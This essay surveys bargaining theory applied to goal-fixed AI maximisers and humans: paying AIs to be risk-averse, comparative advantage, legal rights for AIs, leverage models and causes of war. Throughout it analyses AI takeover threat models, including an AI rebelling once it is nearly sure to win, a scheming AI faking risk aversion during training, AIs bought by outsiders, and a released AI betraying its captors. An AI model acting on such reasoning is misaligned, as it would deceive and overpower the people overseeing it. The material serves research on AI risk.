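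Some risk-averse agents turn down a favourable bet once but would accept a thousand independent copies of it, because the wins and losses tend to even out. An agent with this function has what economists call constant absolute risk aversion, and if it rejects one such bet, it also rejects the whole series. A human millionaire will usually risk $100 more readily than a poor person, but this agent's choices between gambles stay the same however rich it becomes. Its existing wealth multiplies e^(−0.01x) by the same factor in every option, so it doesn't affect how the options rank.

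### Deals between agents with different curves

Two risk-neutral agents gain nothing from dividing steel if fighting over it destroys none. Risk aversion can create a gain even then. Suppose two agents have equal chances of winning 900 units in a fight. One is risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of the steel it gets, and the other is risk-neutral. The risk-averse agent would accept a guaranteed 225 units instead of fighting, and the risk-neutral agent would accept 450. Both would therefore accept any division that gives the risk-averse agent between 225 and 450 units.

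The maximiser's attitude to risk also weakens its bargaining position. Nash's formula gives it about 332 units and its rival 568, although they were equally likely to win.

Risk-seeking agents can also benefit from a partner with the opposite attitude. In Yass's story, two friends, Amicus and Vespasian, don't yet know whether they will each have 10 gold pieces or each have 40. Amicus is risk-averse and Vespasian risk-seeking. They agree that Vespasian will give Amicus some gold if they turn out poor, and Amicus will give Vespasian the same amount if they turn out rich.

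Suppose the amount is 5 pieces, Amicus's utility is the square root of his gold, and Vespasian's is the square of his. Without the pact, Amicus's expected utility is 4.74 and Vespasian's is 850. With it, Amicus has 15 or 35 pieces and an expected utility of 4.89, while Vespasian has 5 or 45 pieces and an expected utility of 1,025. The two utility scales aren't comparable, but each man gains on his own scale. The pact benefits both by moving risk from Amicus, who dislikes it, to Vespasian, who likes it, without changing the total amount of gold.

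### When two risk-seekers meet

Tomasik gives an example of an agent that would rather not compromise. It believes that the value of a happy brain grows with the square of the brain's size, and it wants to turn all the matter it can reach into one brain. If the total is M, an even chance of getting all of it is worth M²/2, while a guaranteed half is worth (M/2)² = M²/4. The agent would therefore gamble rather than take the half. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare but advises caution about the possibility.

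Two maximisers who each value steel at the square of its quantity may be unable to agree on how to divide it. If they fight over 900 units, each has an equal chance of winning, and the fight destroys 10% of the steel. The winner would get 810 units, worth 810² = 656,100, so fighting has an expected value of 328,050 to each. Each would need about 573 units for certain to match that. Together they would need 1,146, so no division of the 900 units can satisfy both.

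Two risk-neutral agents can find an acceptable split if a fight would destroy any of the steel. Quadratic agents come closer than any other ordinary maximiser discussed so far to the popular image of a machine that won't compromise, because two equally matched ones can find an acceptable split only if a fight would destroy more than about 29% of the steel.

But instead of dividing the steel, they could toss a fair coin for all 900 units. Each would then have an even chance of 900² = 810,000, for an expected utility of 405,000. That beats the 328,050 from fighting and the 202,500 from an equal split. Both agents prefer the coin toss to war because it destroys no steel, which is also why two risk-neutral agents prefer a split to war.

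The argument doesn't depend on equal odds. If one agent had a 2/3 chance of winning the fight, the two could hold a lottery with the same odds, and each would still do about 23% better than by fighting, since 900² is about 23% more than 810². A comment on Yass's essay proposes this kind of arrangement, with a coin biased to reflect the agents' relative power. The agents might also trade beforehand so that there was more to win.

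The loser has to hand over everything after the coin lands, so each agent needs a way to convince the other that it will. They would face the same problem with a split. If they can solve it, two agents that would each reject half the steel can still reach an agreement that benefits both, by tossing a coin for all of it.

Yass considers a more extreme agent, whose utility doubles with every additional unit of resources. If it had a 50% chance of winning everything, it would give up that chance only for a guaranteed share of all but one unit, since losing one unit halves its utility. In his story, such an agent has taken over the whole world except for a townhouse, where the last human lives with a bomb that could destroy the accessible universe. The agent's best plan for seizing the house has a one in eighty billion chance of success. It tries anyway, and the bomb destroys everything.

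A commenter points out that even this pair missed a deal. The human could have offered the agent a lottery with slightly better odds than the attack. If the agent won, it would get the house, and if it lost, it would shut down and give back the world. The agent would prefer this to attacking, and the human would almost certainly get the world back. The deal favours the human so heavily because the agent cares so little about the outcomes in which it loses.

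Another commenter argues that we are unlikely to meet a powerful agent like this, because it would keep staking everything it had until it lost. Yass is not fully convinced, because chances to gain a lot by risking everything may be uncommon, and a superintelligence with many copies of itself may find it hard to put its own survival at risk. Others suggest that a risk-seeking agent might see the universe as finite and concentrate on securing all of it.

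### Could a company train an AI to be cheap?

In theory, an agent can care only about paperclips, never change its goal, and still accept $394 instead of an even chance at the universe. That follows from its utility function, whether or not anyone ever builds such an agent. Thornley and MacAskill also claim that, in practice, AI companies have a reasonable chance of making their systems risk-averse and should consider trying. They see this as an extra line of defence in case attempts to give AIs good goals fail.

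Their simplest methods use existing techniques, such as writing risk aversion into the document that sets out how a model should behave, or training the model on hypothetical choices. More ambitiously, a company could offer an AI real gambles, such as a choice between $4 for certain and an even chance of $10, train it to choose according to the desired utility function, and let it spend the winnings. The company could also adapt ordinary training by paying the AI according to its score, with the pay scale set so that maximising the score is equivalent to maximising the desired utility.

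They argue that risk aversion is easier to train into an AI than good values. A trainer can calculate which gamble the AI should choose, whereas it can be very hard to tell whether millions of lines of code follow an instruction. Training also needn't instil a precise goal, because paperclips, staples or pens would all be tolerable if the AI's demand for resources levelled off soon enough.

Current models are well short of even the milder target for risk aversion. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured how much of a gamble's expected value various models would give up for certainty. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 gave up about 5% at the lowest stakes and roughly 15% at $10 million. GPT 5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10 and gave up about 8% at the highest stakes, while two smaller models stayed close to neutral throughout. A model that gives up 15% would accept about $8.5 million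 in place of an even chance of $20 million. The agent with a price of $3.93 million in the table would accept about $693,000.

The change in risk attitudes with stakes matters because the proposal depends on how an AI behaves at stakes that no trainer can safely offer. Thornley and MacAskill suggest training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes up to $100,000, but they acknowledge a huge gap between that and a real chance to take over the world. They cite early experiments by Kristina Zhang and colleagues, in which language models trained on small gambles stayed substantially, though imperfectly, risk-averse at astronomical stakes. That is encouraging, but the models were answering questions about vast prizes, not deciding whether to seize one. A scheming AI could also fake risk aversion during training, so Thornley and MacAskill hope to instil risk aversion before an AI is capable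 of faking it.

Some critics worry that a risk-averse AI would do timid or shoddy work. The reply is that an AI can be cautious with its own money without being cautious with its employer's. Hedge funds, for example, set pay to encourage traders to take risks with the fund's money, even if those traders are cautious with their own savings. If nobody can yet judge the work, as with much research on AI safety, the company can promise to pay later. For payment after five years, the $394 rises to about $633.

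An agent that hates bad outcomes may still prefer cooperating to seizing power to prevent them. Thornley and MacAskill imagine an AI that wants blue paperclips and hates red ones, and faces a 20% chance of a disaster that creates 2,000 red ones. Rebelling halves that risk to 10%, because a successful rebellion would prevent the disaster. If the AI cooperates, it has a 51% chance of being able to buy 394 blue paperclips, which would make the disaster only about 2% as bad by its own measure. The chance of a disaster without this relief is 9.8%, and the AI narrowly prefers to cooperate. The argument works only if the AI can use its wages to soften the disaster, since they lose much of their appeal if only taking over would help.

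Manipulation is a harder problem, because if a company can buy an AI's loyalty for $394, a criminal or a hostile government might be able to buy it too. Thornley and MacAskill reply that this AI cares more about whether an offer is credible than about its size. If it thinks the company has a 51% chance of paying $394 and an outsider has at most a 50% chance of paying, the outsider can't win it over even by offering the universe. The company can build up a record of paying, and the AI has reason to doubt a stranger's offer because it might be a test.

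This reply works only while the company is more credible than the outsider. If the AI thought the outsider had a 52% chance of paying and the company a 51% chance, the outsider's offer of $400 would be worth 0.5105 to the AI. The company could not match that with any offer, because even a 51% chance of the whole universe is worth only 0.51. Critics have also pointed out that an outsider could use threats instead of bribes. Defenders answer that developers can watch the AI more closely than outsiders can, so they can tie rewards and penalties more tightly to what it does.

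Another objection is that payment may only delay a takeover attempt. A risk-neutral AI might rebel early, fail, and alert everyone to the danger, whereas a risk-averse one would collect its wages until it was strong enough to be almost sure of winning. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether the proposal would remove such "warning shots". The reply was that an AI could reveal its misalignment in return for payment, which would give a similar warning without the damage.

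Some critics doubt that the effect would be similar, since people would probably take a failed takeover more seriously than evidence that a laboratory had bought from its own AI. Defenders respond that anyone with access to the AI could run a simple test, such as telling it to give $100 to a particular charity and watching where the money went. They add that waiting for a failed rebellion risks a successful one.

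The objection that wages provide time rather than lasting safety seems right, and Thornley and MacAskill accept that wages would not restrain an AI that was nearly certain to win. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.01 and a secure $800, an AI would rebel only if it put its chance of success above about 99.97%. Thornley and MacAskill hope that companies would use the time to pay weaker AIs to help make the stronger ones safe.

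## What happens when a maximiser can win without a deal

An AI cautious enough to work for $394 would still rebel if it were almost certain to succeed. A plain paperclip maximiser, which values every paperclip equally, would rebel with a much lower chance of success. Once it can reliably beat its trading partners using few resources, they may have nothing to offer that it couldn't take.

According to Arbital, people who hope a paperclip maximiser would still make a deal tend to treat it as a political opponent they could win over. They think of a plan that suits humans and yields some paperclips, then look for reasons why the machine should prefer it, much as an employee might tell the boss that a raise would be good for the company. Those reasons would not sway the machine, and for almost any plan that is nice to humans there will be a nastier one that yields more paperclips.

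Keeping humans alive could give the machine useful ideas from their varied experience, but it could get more by taking human brains apart, archiving the information in them, and simulating a much wider range of minds in a much wider range of situations.

Arbital offers exercises for readers who keep thinking of reasons for mercy. One is to estimate how many paperclips an agent could make by converting every galaxy within its reach, then ask how a plan that spares humans could produce more. Another is to replace the agent with a time machine that emits whatever signals lead to the most paperclips, since nobody would try to persuade a time machine. The article also compares the mistake to one biologists often made before the 1960s, when they argued that natural selection would lead animals to limit their own breeding for the sake of the environment.

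This is a fair account of how a maximiser chooses. The paperclip maximiser that accepted 540 units of steel instead of fighting was also taking the best plan it could find. But a plan's yield has to take into account the risk of carrying it out and the resources used in doing so. An agent with an even chance of losing a war can't count on converting every galaxy, so it shouldn't compare a deal with the yield from converting them all.

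### Comparative advantage

People who hope that a superior AI would still trade with humans often appeal to the economist David Ricardo's idea of comparative advantage. It shows that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, illustrates it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

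| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make 10 hot dogs | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| Time to make 15 buns | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| Total work without trade | 26 hours | 50 hours |
| Total work with trade | 25 hours | 45 hours |

Freedonia makes both buns and hot dogs faster than Sylvania, but its lead is bigger in buns. It spends 8 hours baking 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 hot dogs, which would have taken it 9 hours to make. Sylvania spends 15 hours making those hot dogs and avoids 20 hours of baking. Trade saves Freedonia one hour and Sylvania five.

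The calculation assumes that the Sylvanians will keep living and working on their own land whatever Freedonia does. Suppose instead that Freedonia can seize the land without losing anything and settle it with its own workers, who also work 50 hours. They would make about 58 hot dogs and 58 buns at Freedonian speeds, and Freedonia could keep them all. Ricardo's result is still true, and Freedonia would still rather trade with Sylvania than ignore it. But conquest would give it far more than the single hour it saved by trading.

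Yudkowsky points out that, despite comparative advantage, people sent horses to glue factories once they had cars, because a horse's work isn't always worth the hay it eats. He also notes that comparative advantage didn't guarantee that Europeans would gain more by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land. Aydin Mohseni's *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) adds that the United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles took over their work.

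### AIs that still need people

But trade could last longer than the example of the horses suggests. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It is better than humans at both mathematics and maintaining the computers it runs on. Whether it should hire humans to do the maintenance depends on what it is short of.

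If an AI that maximises finding primes is short of computer chips, any chip it uses to steer a repair robot can't be used to find primes. Humans don't need AI chips to live, so it can hire them to look after the servers and give them something it can spare in return, such as energy or the formula for a vaccine. If it is short of energy, however, humans are competitors, because they need energy to survive and the AI could do the same repairs with less. It would then do best to seize the world's power supply and let them starve.

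Salib and Goldstein think that an AI's greater ability might sometimes make human labour useful again. An AI short of energy could help build fusion reactors, after which chips might become its bottleneck. That is possible, but chips take energy to make. Salib and Goldstein also draw on the economics writer Noah Smith's case for lasting human jobs. Mohseni notes that Smith allows an exception to that case, accepting that if energy can be turned into computing, it could make economic sense to starve humans to make more AI.

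Salib and Goldstein want the law to make trade attractive while AIs still need people. An AI's owner can now delete it, retrain it or take anything it earns. They think this puts people and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would be better off at peace. In their illustration, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

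One proposed remedy is to give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Each side could then get a payoff of 3 from every ordinary exchange, such as trading computing power for a vaccine. After 1,667 exchanges, each would have gained 5,001, which is more than it could get from a successful attack, so even an AI that cared only about prime numbers would have a selfish reason not to kill the people it trades with.

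The result depends on how long both sides expect trade to last. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and suggest that including it would generally just mean more exchanges before peace became the better choice. That holds only if the discount is very small. If each exchange had a 0.1% chance of being the last, even trade with no fixed end would have an expected value of 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, and attacking would still be better. Trade also doesn't remove the danger that both sides attack out of fear, since a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading.

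Salib and Goldstein make this case only for AIs of moderate power. They accept that an all-powerful AI would have no reason to cooperate, since it would lose almost nothing by attacking and gain nothing from human labour. They also admit that a moderately powerful AI might use its legal rights to grow until it was nearly all-powerful, and suggest forbidding AIs from improving themselves without human oversight.

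Still, they think an AI would have to be very powerful before it could ignore the losses a war would bring. It would need cheap weapons that killed humans, left everything else intact, and worked too fast for humans to destroy the resources they were about to lose. Humans might even set up a system to destroy resources automatically after a takeover, as Russia is said to have done with its nuclear arsenal.

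### What a fully independent AI would concede

Mohseni built a model that treats usefulness and the power to cause damage as two forms of leverage. Humans and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources, and three quantities describe the AI's position:

- θ is its independence, the fraction of its full output that it could still produce without human help.
- γ is its cost of conflict, the fraction of its full output that it would lose if the two sides failed to agree.
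- α is its care for humans, the weight it gives to their welfare compared with its own goal.

For a paperclip maximiser, α is zero. Suppose it could make 1,000 paperclips with all the resources and full human cooperation. If it leaves humans a share x, it makes 1,000 × (1 − x). (This assumes that x is large enough to keep human workers and institutions going.) If there is no agreement, it keeps everything but loses the humans' help and pays the cost of conflict, so it makes 1,000 × (θ − γ). It therefore prefers the agreement if

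x < (1 − θ) + γ.

The first term is what humans contribute and the second is the damage they can do. An AI that would lose 10% of its output without human help, and another 5% in a conflict, would accept leaving humans up to 15% of the resources.

If the AI is fully independent, θ is 1 and the first term disappears. The AI will then concede only a share smaller than γ, the fraction it would lose in a conflict. If it would lose nothing in a conflict, it won't concede anything.

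Suppose an AI could make 1,000 paperclips with all the resources, and humans need 10% of those resources to be as well off as they were before AI. Conceding that share would leave the AI with 900 paperclips. If a conflict would reduce its output by 5%, it would make 950 paperclips by fighting, so it refuses the deal. If a conflict would reduce its output by 15%, it would make only 850, so it concedes the 10%. A deal that gives humans what they need is therefore possible only if conflict would reduce the AI's output by more than 10%.

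The 10% has some basis in the formula Mohseni uses for his calculations, where human welfare depends on the amount of resources humans have multiplied by how productive those resources are for them. Before AI, humans had all the resources. If AI makes resources ten times as productive for them, they need only a tenth of the total to be as well off as before. If it makes them a hundred times as productive, they need 1%.

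As an AI's output grows, satisfying humans therefore takes a smaller share of it, but growth can also weaken humans' leverage. If humans can destroy enough to prevent 100 paperclips, they threaten 10% of the output of an AI that can make 1,000, but only 0.1% if it can make 100,000. Whether a good deal remains possible depends on whether the share they need shrinks faster than the share they can threaten. Mohseni's model doesn't settle this. He assumes that AIs become more independent and harder to hurt as they become more capable, and he acknowledges that new kinds of work for humans might keep appearing.

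In this model, comparative advantage means that humans add something to what the AI can produce, so θ is less than 1. But an AI that would lose only 2% of its output without them won't give them 10% of the resources in return for their help.

Humans may not even get the 2%. Mohseni shows that if several groups can supply the same thing, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about trying to sell an Oreo cookie to the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77. Even if Arnault would get more than $77 worth of enjoyment from it, he won't pay that much if he can buy one elsewhere for less.

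An AI that cared enough about humans would give them resources even if they had no leverage, but it might have to care a great deal. Mohseni considers a fully independent AI that loses nothing from conflict and can always use more resources. If humans need 10% of the resources, the AI must give their welfare a weight of at least 14% when its capability is 1 in his units, 94% when it is 100, and 99.9% when it is 10,000. The exact figures depend on how one measures the two sides' payoffs, but the rise towards 100% doesn't. The required weight would level off if the AI could fully satisfy its goal.

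### A deal can exist and still be bad

Mohseni judges whether humans benefit by comparing their position with the world before AI. He takes this standard from biology, where a mutualism is a relationship that leaves both species better off than they would be without each other. Bargaining theory instead predicts that each side will get at least its disagreement point, which is what it would get without a deal. For humans facing a powerful AI, that could be far worse than what they had before.

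Suppose again that humans need 10% of the resources to match their old standard of living. The AI is fully independent, and a conflict would reduce its output by 4% and leave humans with 20% of the welfare they had before AI. Using Mohseni's formula for welfare, humans would accept any share above about 1.4%, and the AI would concede any share below 4%. A deal is therefore possible, but even a 4% share would leave humans only about half as well off as they were before AI.

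Being needed doesn't fully protect humans either. An AI with all the bargaining power would give them just enough to keep them working, or just enough to stop them from preferring conflict, whichever was more. Either amount could leave them worse off than before.

When people ask whether an AI would compromise with us, they often mean a compromise we would welcome. In this example, the paperclip maximiser is willing to compromise, but humans lose half of what they had.

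### Less reason to harm us?

Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, is more hopeful about AIs that no longer need humans. He supports legal rights for AIs for much the same reasons as Salib and Goldstein. In a discussion below the essay, he adds that as humans matter less to the economy, AIs will be able to harm them more easily but will have less reason to. He compares humans in that position to hunter-gatherers, who almost never interfere with the plans of anyone in a modern city. If hunter-gatherers controlled the world's major governments, people who hated their policies might have a reason to fight them, but as things are there is no point.

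Barnett anticipates the reply that humans might end up more like wild animals, which people kill without hostility when they clear a forest. He expects humans to fare better.

A critic in the same discussion argues that the bargains available to humans would get steadily worse. As the AIs had less to lose from war and humans had less to offer, a negotiated settlement would look more and more like extortion. Eventually the AIs might offer humans a painless death if they didn't resist, and even that could be better for both sides than a war. Barnett answers that extortion might happen but would not leave humans worse off than if AIs had never existed, because AIs would create so much wealth that humans could still have something like a comfortable retirement. He acknowledges that he hasn't fully defended this view.

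Barnett is right that an AI has less reason to attack people who can't obstruct it. But a paperclip maximiser has another motive, because humans occupy land and use energy that it could use to make paperclips. Mohseni agrees that humans would keep what they had if an AI could get what it wanted without touching their resources. An AI with an insatiable goal can't, because it can always use more. It wouldn't have to start a war, since it could outbid humans for land, energy and materials. Barnett's promise of a comfortable retirement for humans also depends on the AI having a reason to share its wealth. In Mohseni's model, an AI that doesn't care about humans has such a reason only if they are useful or dangerous to it.

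The vastness of space doesn't give a maximiser a reason to compromise either. Yudkowsky imagines superintelligent AIs that surround the Sun with a shell of solar collectors. Leaving a gap so that sunlight could still reach Earth would lose them about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. He compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, to send you $77. Arnault could easily afford it but has no reason to do it, and the AIs would have no reason to leave the gap unless they cared about something on Earth that needed the light.

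The argument works against anyone who expects an AI to show mercy just because it would lose little by doing so. But because it would lose so little, humans would also need very little leverage. By Mohseni's rule, a fully independent AI that cared nothing for humans would still leave the gap if it would lose more than one part in 2.2 billion of its output by fighting them. Yudkowsky's AIs refuse because he assumes humans can't inflict even that loss.

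Many stories about paperclip maximisers begin after the machine has won, when nobody can set back its goal. The table shows how much the same agent would concede before that point. The agent in the table is fully independent, gives no weight to human welfare, trusts the other side to keep the deal, and gets nothing if it loses. It would insist on the share it could expect from fighting and concede up to all of the rest.

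| Chance of winning | Resources destroyed | Most it would concede | Would it leave humans 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | No |
| 100% | 5% | 5% | No |
| 95% | 5% | 9.75% | No |
| 90% | 5% | 14.5% | Yes |
| 50% | 20% | 60% | Yes |

The agent wants as many paperclips as possible in every row. In the first row, it refuses to compromise, as people often imagine such a machine would, because it can have everything without giving anything up. If a rival AI then sided with the humans and cut the agent's chance of winning to 90%, with 5% of the resources at risk, the agent would offer them a tenth of everything rather than fight.

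## Why maximisers that would gain from a deal may still fail to reach one

Suppose the paperclip maximiser turns down the staple maximiser's offer of 550 units of the disputed steel, ten more than it can expect to get by fighting. It may have overestimated its chance of winning, expected the staple maximiser to break the agreement, or hoped to get 600 by waiting. In any of these cases, it might have accepted a larger offer, or the same offer with a guarantee. A rejected offer, or even a war, is therefore weak evidence that an agent would never trade.

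Fearon gave two main explanations for wars that a settlement could have prevented. Each side may have private information and a reason to misrepresent it, or one side may stand to gain later by breaking the agreement. Both explanations apply equally to maximisers with fixed goals. A maximiser can also lose a good deal by holding out for a better one.

### Private information and bluffing

In the running example, the paperclip maximiser needs at least 540 of the 900 units of steel and the staple maximiser at least 270 when both know the odds. Suppose the staple maximiser has a secret weapon that gives it an even chance of winning. It now needs at least 405 units. The paperclip maximiser doesn't know about the weapon, so it still wants at least 540. Together they want at least 945 units, which is more than the 900 available.

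The staple maximiser could show its weapon to the paperclip maximiser, but the paperclip maximiser might then build a defence against it. If the staple maximiser only said that it had a weapon, the paperclip maximiser would have little reason to believe it, because a staple maximiser without a weapon would gain by saying the same thing.

A war can also start when nobody is overconfident. Suppose the staple maximiser can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. It knows its rival is either strong, with a 2/3 chance of winning a war, or weak, with a 1/3 chance, and it thinks the two types are equally likely. The rival knows which type it is, and accepts any offer at least as good as fighting.

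| Offer to the paperclip maximiser | If it is weak | If it is strong | Staple maximiser's expected steel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 540 units | Accepts, leaving 360 | Accepts, leaving 360 | 360 |
| 270 units | Accepts, leaving 630 | Fights, leaving an expected 270 | 450 |

The staple maximiser does better with the low offer, even though that offer has a 50% chance of starting a war. It would make the generous offer only if it thought its rival was more than 75% likely to be strong. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, describes this as a trade-off between risk and return. A larger offer is more likely to prevent a war but leaves less for the side that makes it.

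If more bargaining can follow, a strong paperclip maximiser can show its strength by rejecting an offer that a weak one would otherwise accept, so a weak one may reject the same offer to look strong.

Powell thinks private information explains some wars poorly. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. After a few years of fighting, each side usually has a good idea of what the other can do. He also discusses Britain, which went to war in 1939 as it became more certain about Hitler's aims. In the simple bargaining model, a state that knows its opponent's strength always does better by conceding what that strength requires. The staple maximiser keeps 360 units if it concedes 540, and can expect only 270 from fighting. Learning more should therefore lead to peace, but in these cases fighting continued or began.

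### Promises that one side would later gain by breaking

Powell argues instead that two sides may know everything relevant and still be unable to rely on each other's promises. Suppose the mines yield 900 units of steel a year, and whoever wins a war will get 90% of that output from then on. The paperclip maximiser has a 2/3 chance of winning now, but only an even chance from next year, when the staple maximiser finishes its new factories.

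If the paperclip maximiser attacks now, it can expect 540 units a year. Both sides would prefer a permanent split of 585 to 315. But next year the staple maximiser will be able to expect 405 units a year from fighting, so it will no longer accept 315. The paperclip maximiser will then be able to keep at most 495, which is less than it can expect from attacking now.

The staple maximiser could try to make up for this by handing over all 900 units this year. The paperclip maximiser would then get 360 more units this year than it could expect from a war, but it would lose at least 45 units in every later year, which would cancel that gain within eight more years. If the mines will last more than nine years, and the paperclip maximiser values later steel as much as present steel, it should attack now.

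A slower change would be much less dangerous. If the staple maximiser's chance of winning rose to a half in ten equal yearly steps, it could give up all the steel for ten years, and its rival would gain by attacking only if the mines would last more than 90 years. Powell shows that, in general, bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus that peace would save. In the sudden version of the example, the staple maximiser's expected winnings jump by 135 units a year, while peace saves only 90.

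He finds the same mechanism when attacking first brings an advantage. Suppose whoever strikes first has a 2/3 chance of winning. Each side could then expect 540 units from a surprise attack, and no division of 900 units can give both that much. But they can't both strike first, and a war would leave them only 810 units in total, so both would still gain from a peace they could trust.

A concession can also shift power by itself. Fearon's example is the Golan Heights, which Israel captured in 1967. Whoever holds the high ground is stronger in the next dispute, so giving it up makes further demands more likely.

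Powell adds a different problem, which is that staying armed uses up resources. If the two maximisers had to spend 100 units of steel a year deterring each other, while a war would take 90 units a year and leave nobody to deter, they would have more to use after a war. They could avoid both losses by disarming, but only if each could trust the other to do it.

### When nobody can divide the prize

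Fearon accepted that if a prize can't be divided, there could in principle be no settlement that both sides prefer to war, but he doubted that this happened often. Powell argues that such a settlement always exists if fighting does damage, because the two sides could avoid the damage by drawing lots for the prize, as the risk-seeking maximisers could, with the same chances of winning as they would have in a war.

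A deal that awards an indivisible prize to one side again requires the loser to give it up while still armed. Powell compares this to a contract dispute. Both parties may prefer arbitration to an expensive trial, but arbitration achieves little if the loser can go to court afterwards. He therefore treats indivisible stakes as a commitment problem, which leaves two of Fearon's three explanations of war between rational states.

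### Holding out for more

When the paperclip maximiser rejects 550 units, it may simply be haggling. Suppose that holding out will either get it 620 units or lead to a fight worth 540. It should hold out if it thinks the chance of getting 620 is more than one in eight, because at one in eight holding out is worth 540 + 80/8 = 550 units on average. If the gamble fails, the two sides will fight even though both were willing to divide the steel.

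An agent can go further and bind itself in advance. If the paperclip maximiser makes itself unable to accept less than 620 units, and the staple maximiser learns of this in time, the staple maximiser does best to take the remaining 280. But the staple maximiser may already have bound itself to accept no less than 350. The two demands then add up to 970 units when only 900 are available, so the maximisers fight.

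DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes how two AIs, Alice and Bob, could fail to reach a deal. Before they bargain, each can commit to a program, a procedure for deciding what to demand and what to do if talks fail. If Alice has committed to demanding 50% of a resource and Bob 70%, each falls back on its alternative, which may be to start a conflict.

The programs can take each other into account. Alice's program might demand everything if she can prove that Bob's would give in, and otherwise accept no less than half. So she doesn't have to either make an inflexible demand or surrender to whoever commits first. She might also refuse to find out what Bob has committed to, so that he gains nothing by committing early, but Bob might do the same.

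In DiGiovanni's model, this kind of failure can occur even though every commitment is fully credible and neither AI has private information. If AIs could bind themselves more reliably than humans can, they would find it easier to keep promises, but also easier to lock in demands that can't both be met. DiGiovanni leaves out reputation, which might discourage an agent from demanding too much or encourage it to look tough.

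### Goldstein on war between AI and humanity

Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that disagreement about the odds and unreliable promises are especially likely between humans and AIs. He considers AIs that have goals conflicting with ours, can reason strategically, and are roughly as powerful as humanity, because much weaker AIs would pose little danger and much stronger ones would have no more need to bargain with us than we have to bargain with ants.

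The odds of winning a war between humans and AIs would be hard to estimate. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of victory. There would be no earlier wars of this kind to learn from, and biological weapons might not harm a machine. Even an AI's developers can't read its plans from its inner workings.

Uncertainty alone needn't prevent a deal, because both sides might be equally unsure and reach the same estimate. Goldstein gives several reasons to expect different estimates. AIs and humans may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Leaders who can't imagine an AI as anything but an obedient servant may feel certain they would win. Each side also has a reason to bluff, and bluffs work better when the other side knows little.

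Promises would be unreliable because AIs keep improving. More data and computing power make them more capable, sometimes in sudden jumps, and they may learn to speed up their own improvement. People would then expect an AI to reopen any bargain once it became stronger. Some of the obvious terms would also shift power, such as an off-switch, which would weaken the AI, or permission to improve itself, which would strengthen it.

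The more destructive a war would be, the larger the shift in power or the overconfidence needed to prevent a deal. In Powell's simplest model, with very patient parties, a sudden shift in the chance of winning leads to war if it exceeds d/(1 − d), where d is the fraction of the prize that a war would destroy. Overconfidence rules out a deal if the sum of the two sides' estimates of their own chances exceeds 100% by more than the same amount. This threshold is about 11 percentage points if a war would destroy 10% of the prize, 25 points if it would destroy 20%, and 50 points if it would destroy a third. If a war would destroy half the prize, no shift or disagreement is large enough to prevent a deal.

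Goldstein's argument is therefore strongest for a war in which at least one side expects to lose little. That could include a war that ruins human cities, if the AI places no value on them.

He also worries that a war, once started, would be hard to limit. In his illustration, each side gets 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side therefore does best by matching what it expects the other to do. Human enemies have sometimes limited their wars by relying on obvious dividing lines, such as national borders or the difference between soldiers and civilians. It helps if the lines protect both sides, so that sparing the enemy's cities gives the enemy a reason to spare yours. An AI may have no cities, civilians or territory, and its data centres may be inside human cities.

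Goldstein suggests testing AIs' abilities better, limiting how fast they improve, and giving them their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica. He also revives the physicist Leo Szilard's idea of a published price list, which would match each human city to a particular group of AI computers. These proposals are speculative, but each addresses a specific reason bargaining can fail, and none requires the AI to change its goal.

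### Would a maximiser keep its word?

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier distinguished two kinds of maximiser, either of which could care only about paperclips. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever is best for it, given what it expects others to do. A constrained maximiser does its part in an arrangement that benefits everyone, even if it could gain by cheating, as long as it expects the others to do theirs. With anyone it expects to cheat, it behaves like a straightforward maximiser.

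In Salib and Goldstein's example, a lone attacker gets 5,000 and its victim gets nothing. Two straightforward maximisers attack each other and get 1,000 each, while two constrained maximisers who recognise each other don't attack and get 3,000 each. Gauthier concluded that a rational agent would choose to be constrained, because others would then be willing to deal with it.

Whether an agent does better by being constrained depends on how well others can tell constrained agents from straightforward ones. Suppose the agent's partner is constrained and identifies the agent's type correctly with probability r. Suppose also that a constrained agent notices when its partner has misjudged it, and protects itself by attacking too. Being constrained is worth 3,000r + 1,000(1 − r), and being straightforward is worth 1,000r + 5,000(1 − r). The constrained agent does better only if r is greater than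 2/3.

Critics have found gaps in Gauthier's account. One is that if each of us will cooperate only if the other will, neither of us has yet decided what to do. A more serious objection is that an agent could pretend to be constrained and then cheat as soon as it was safe. Guilt, impatience and the strain of keeping up an act stop many people from doing this for long, but a machine might have none of these weaknesses.

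Some pessimists about AI apply this objection to a paperclip maximiser locked inside a computer. Its human captors offer to let it out in return for half the universe. The machine would gain from the deal, since it gets nothing while locked up. But once free and powerful, it could make twice as many paperclips by keeping everything.

Suppose the captors examine the machine and guess that it has a 50% chance of keeping its promise. That gives them an expected quarter of the universe, which may seem better than waiting for someone else to release a worse machine, so they let it out. But they would also have released a treacherous machine that looked just as trustworthy, so this machine loses nothing by betraying them.

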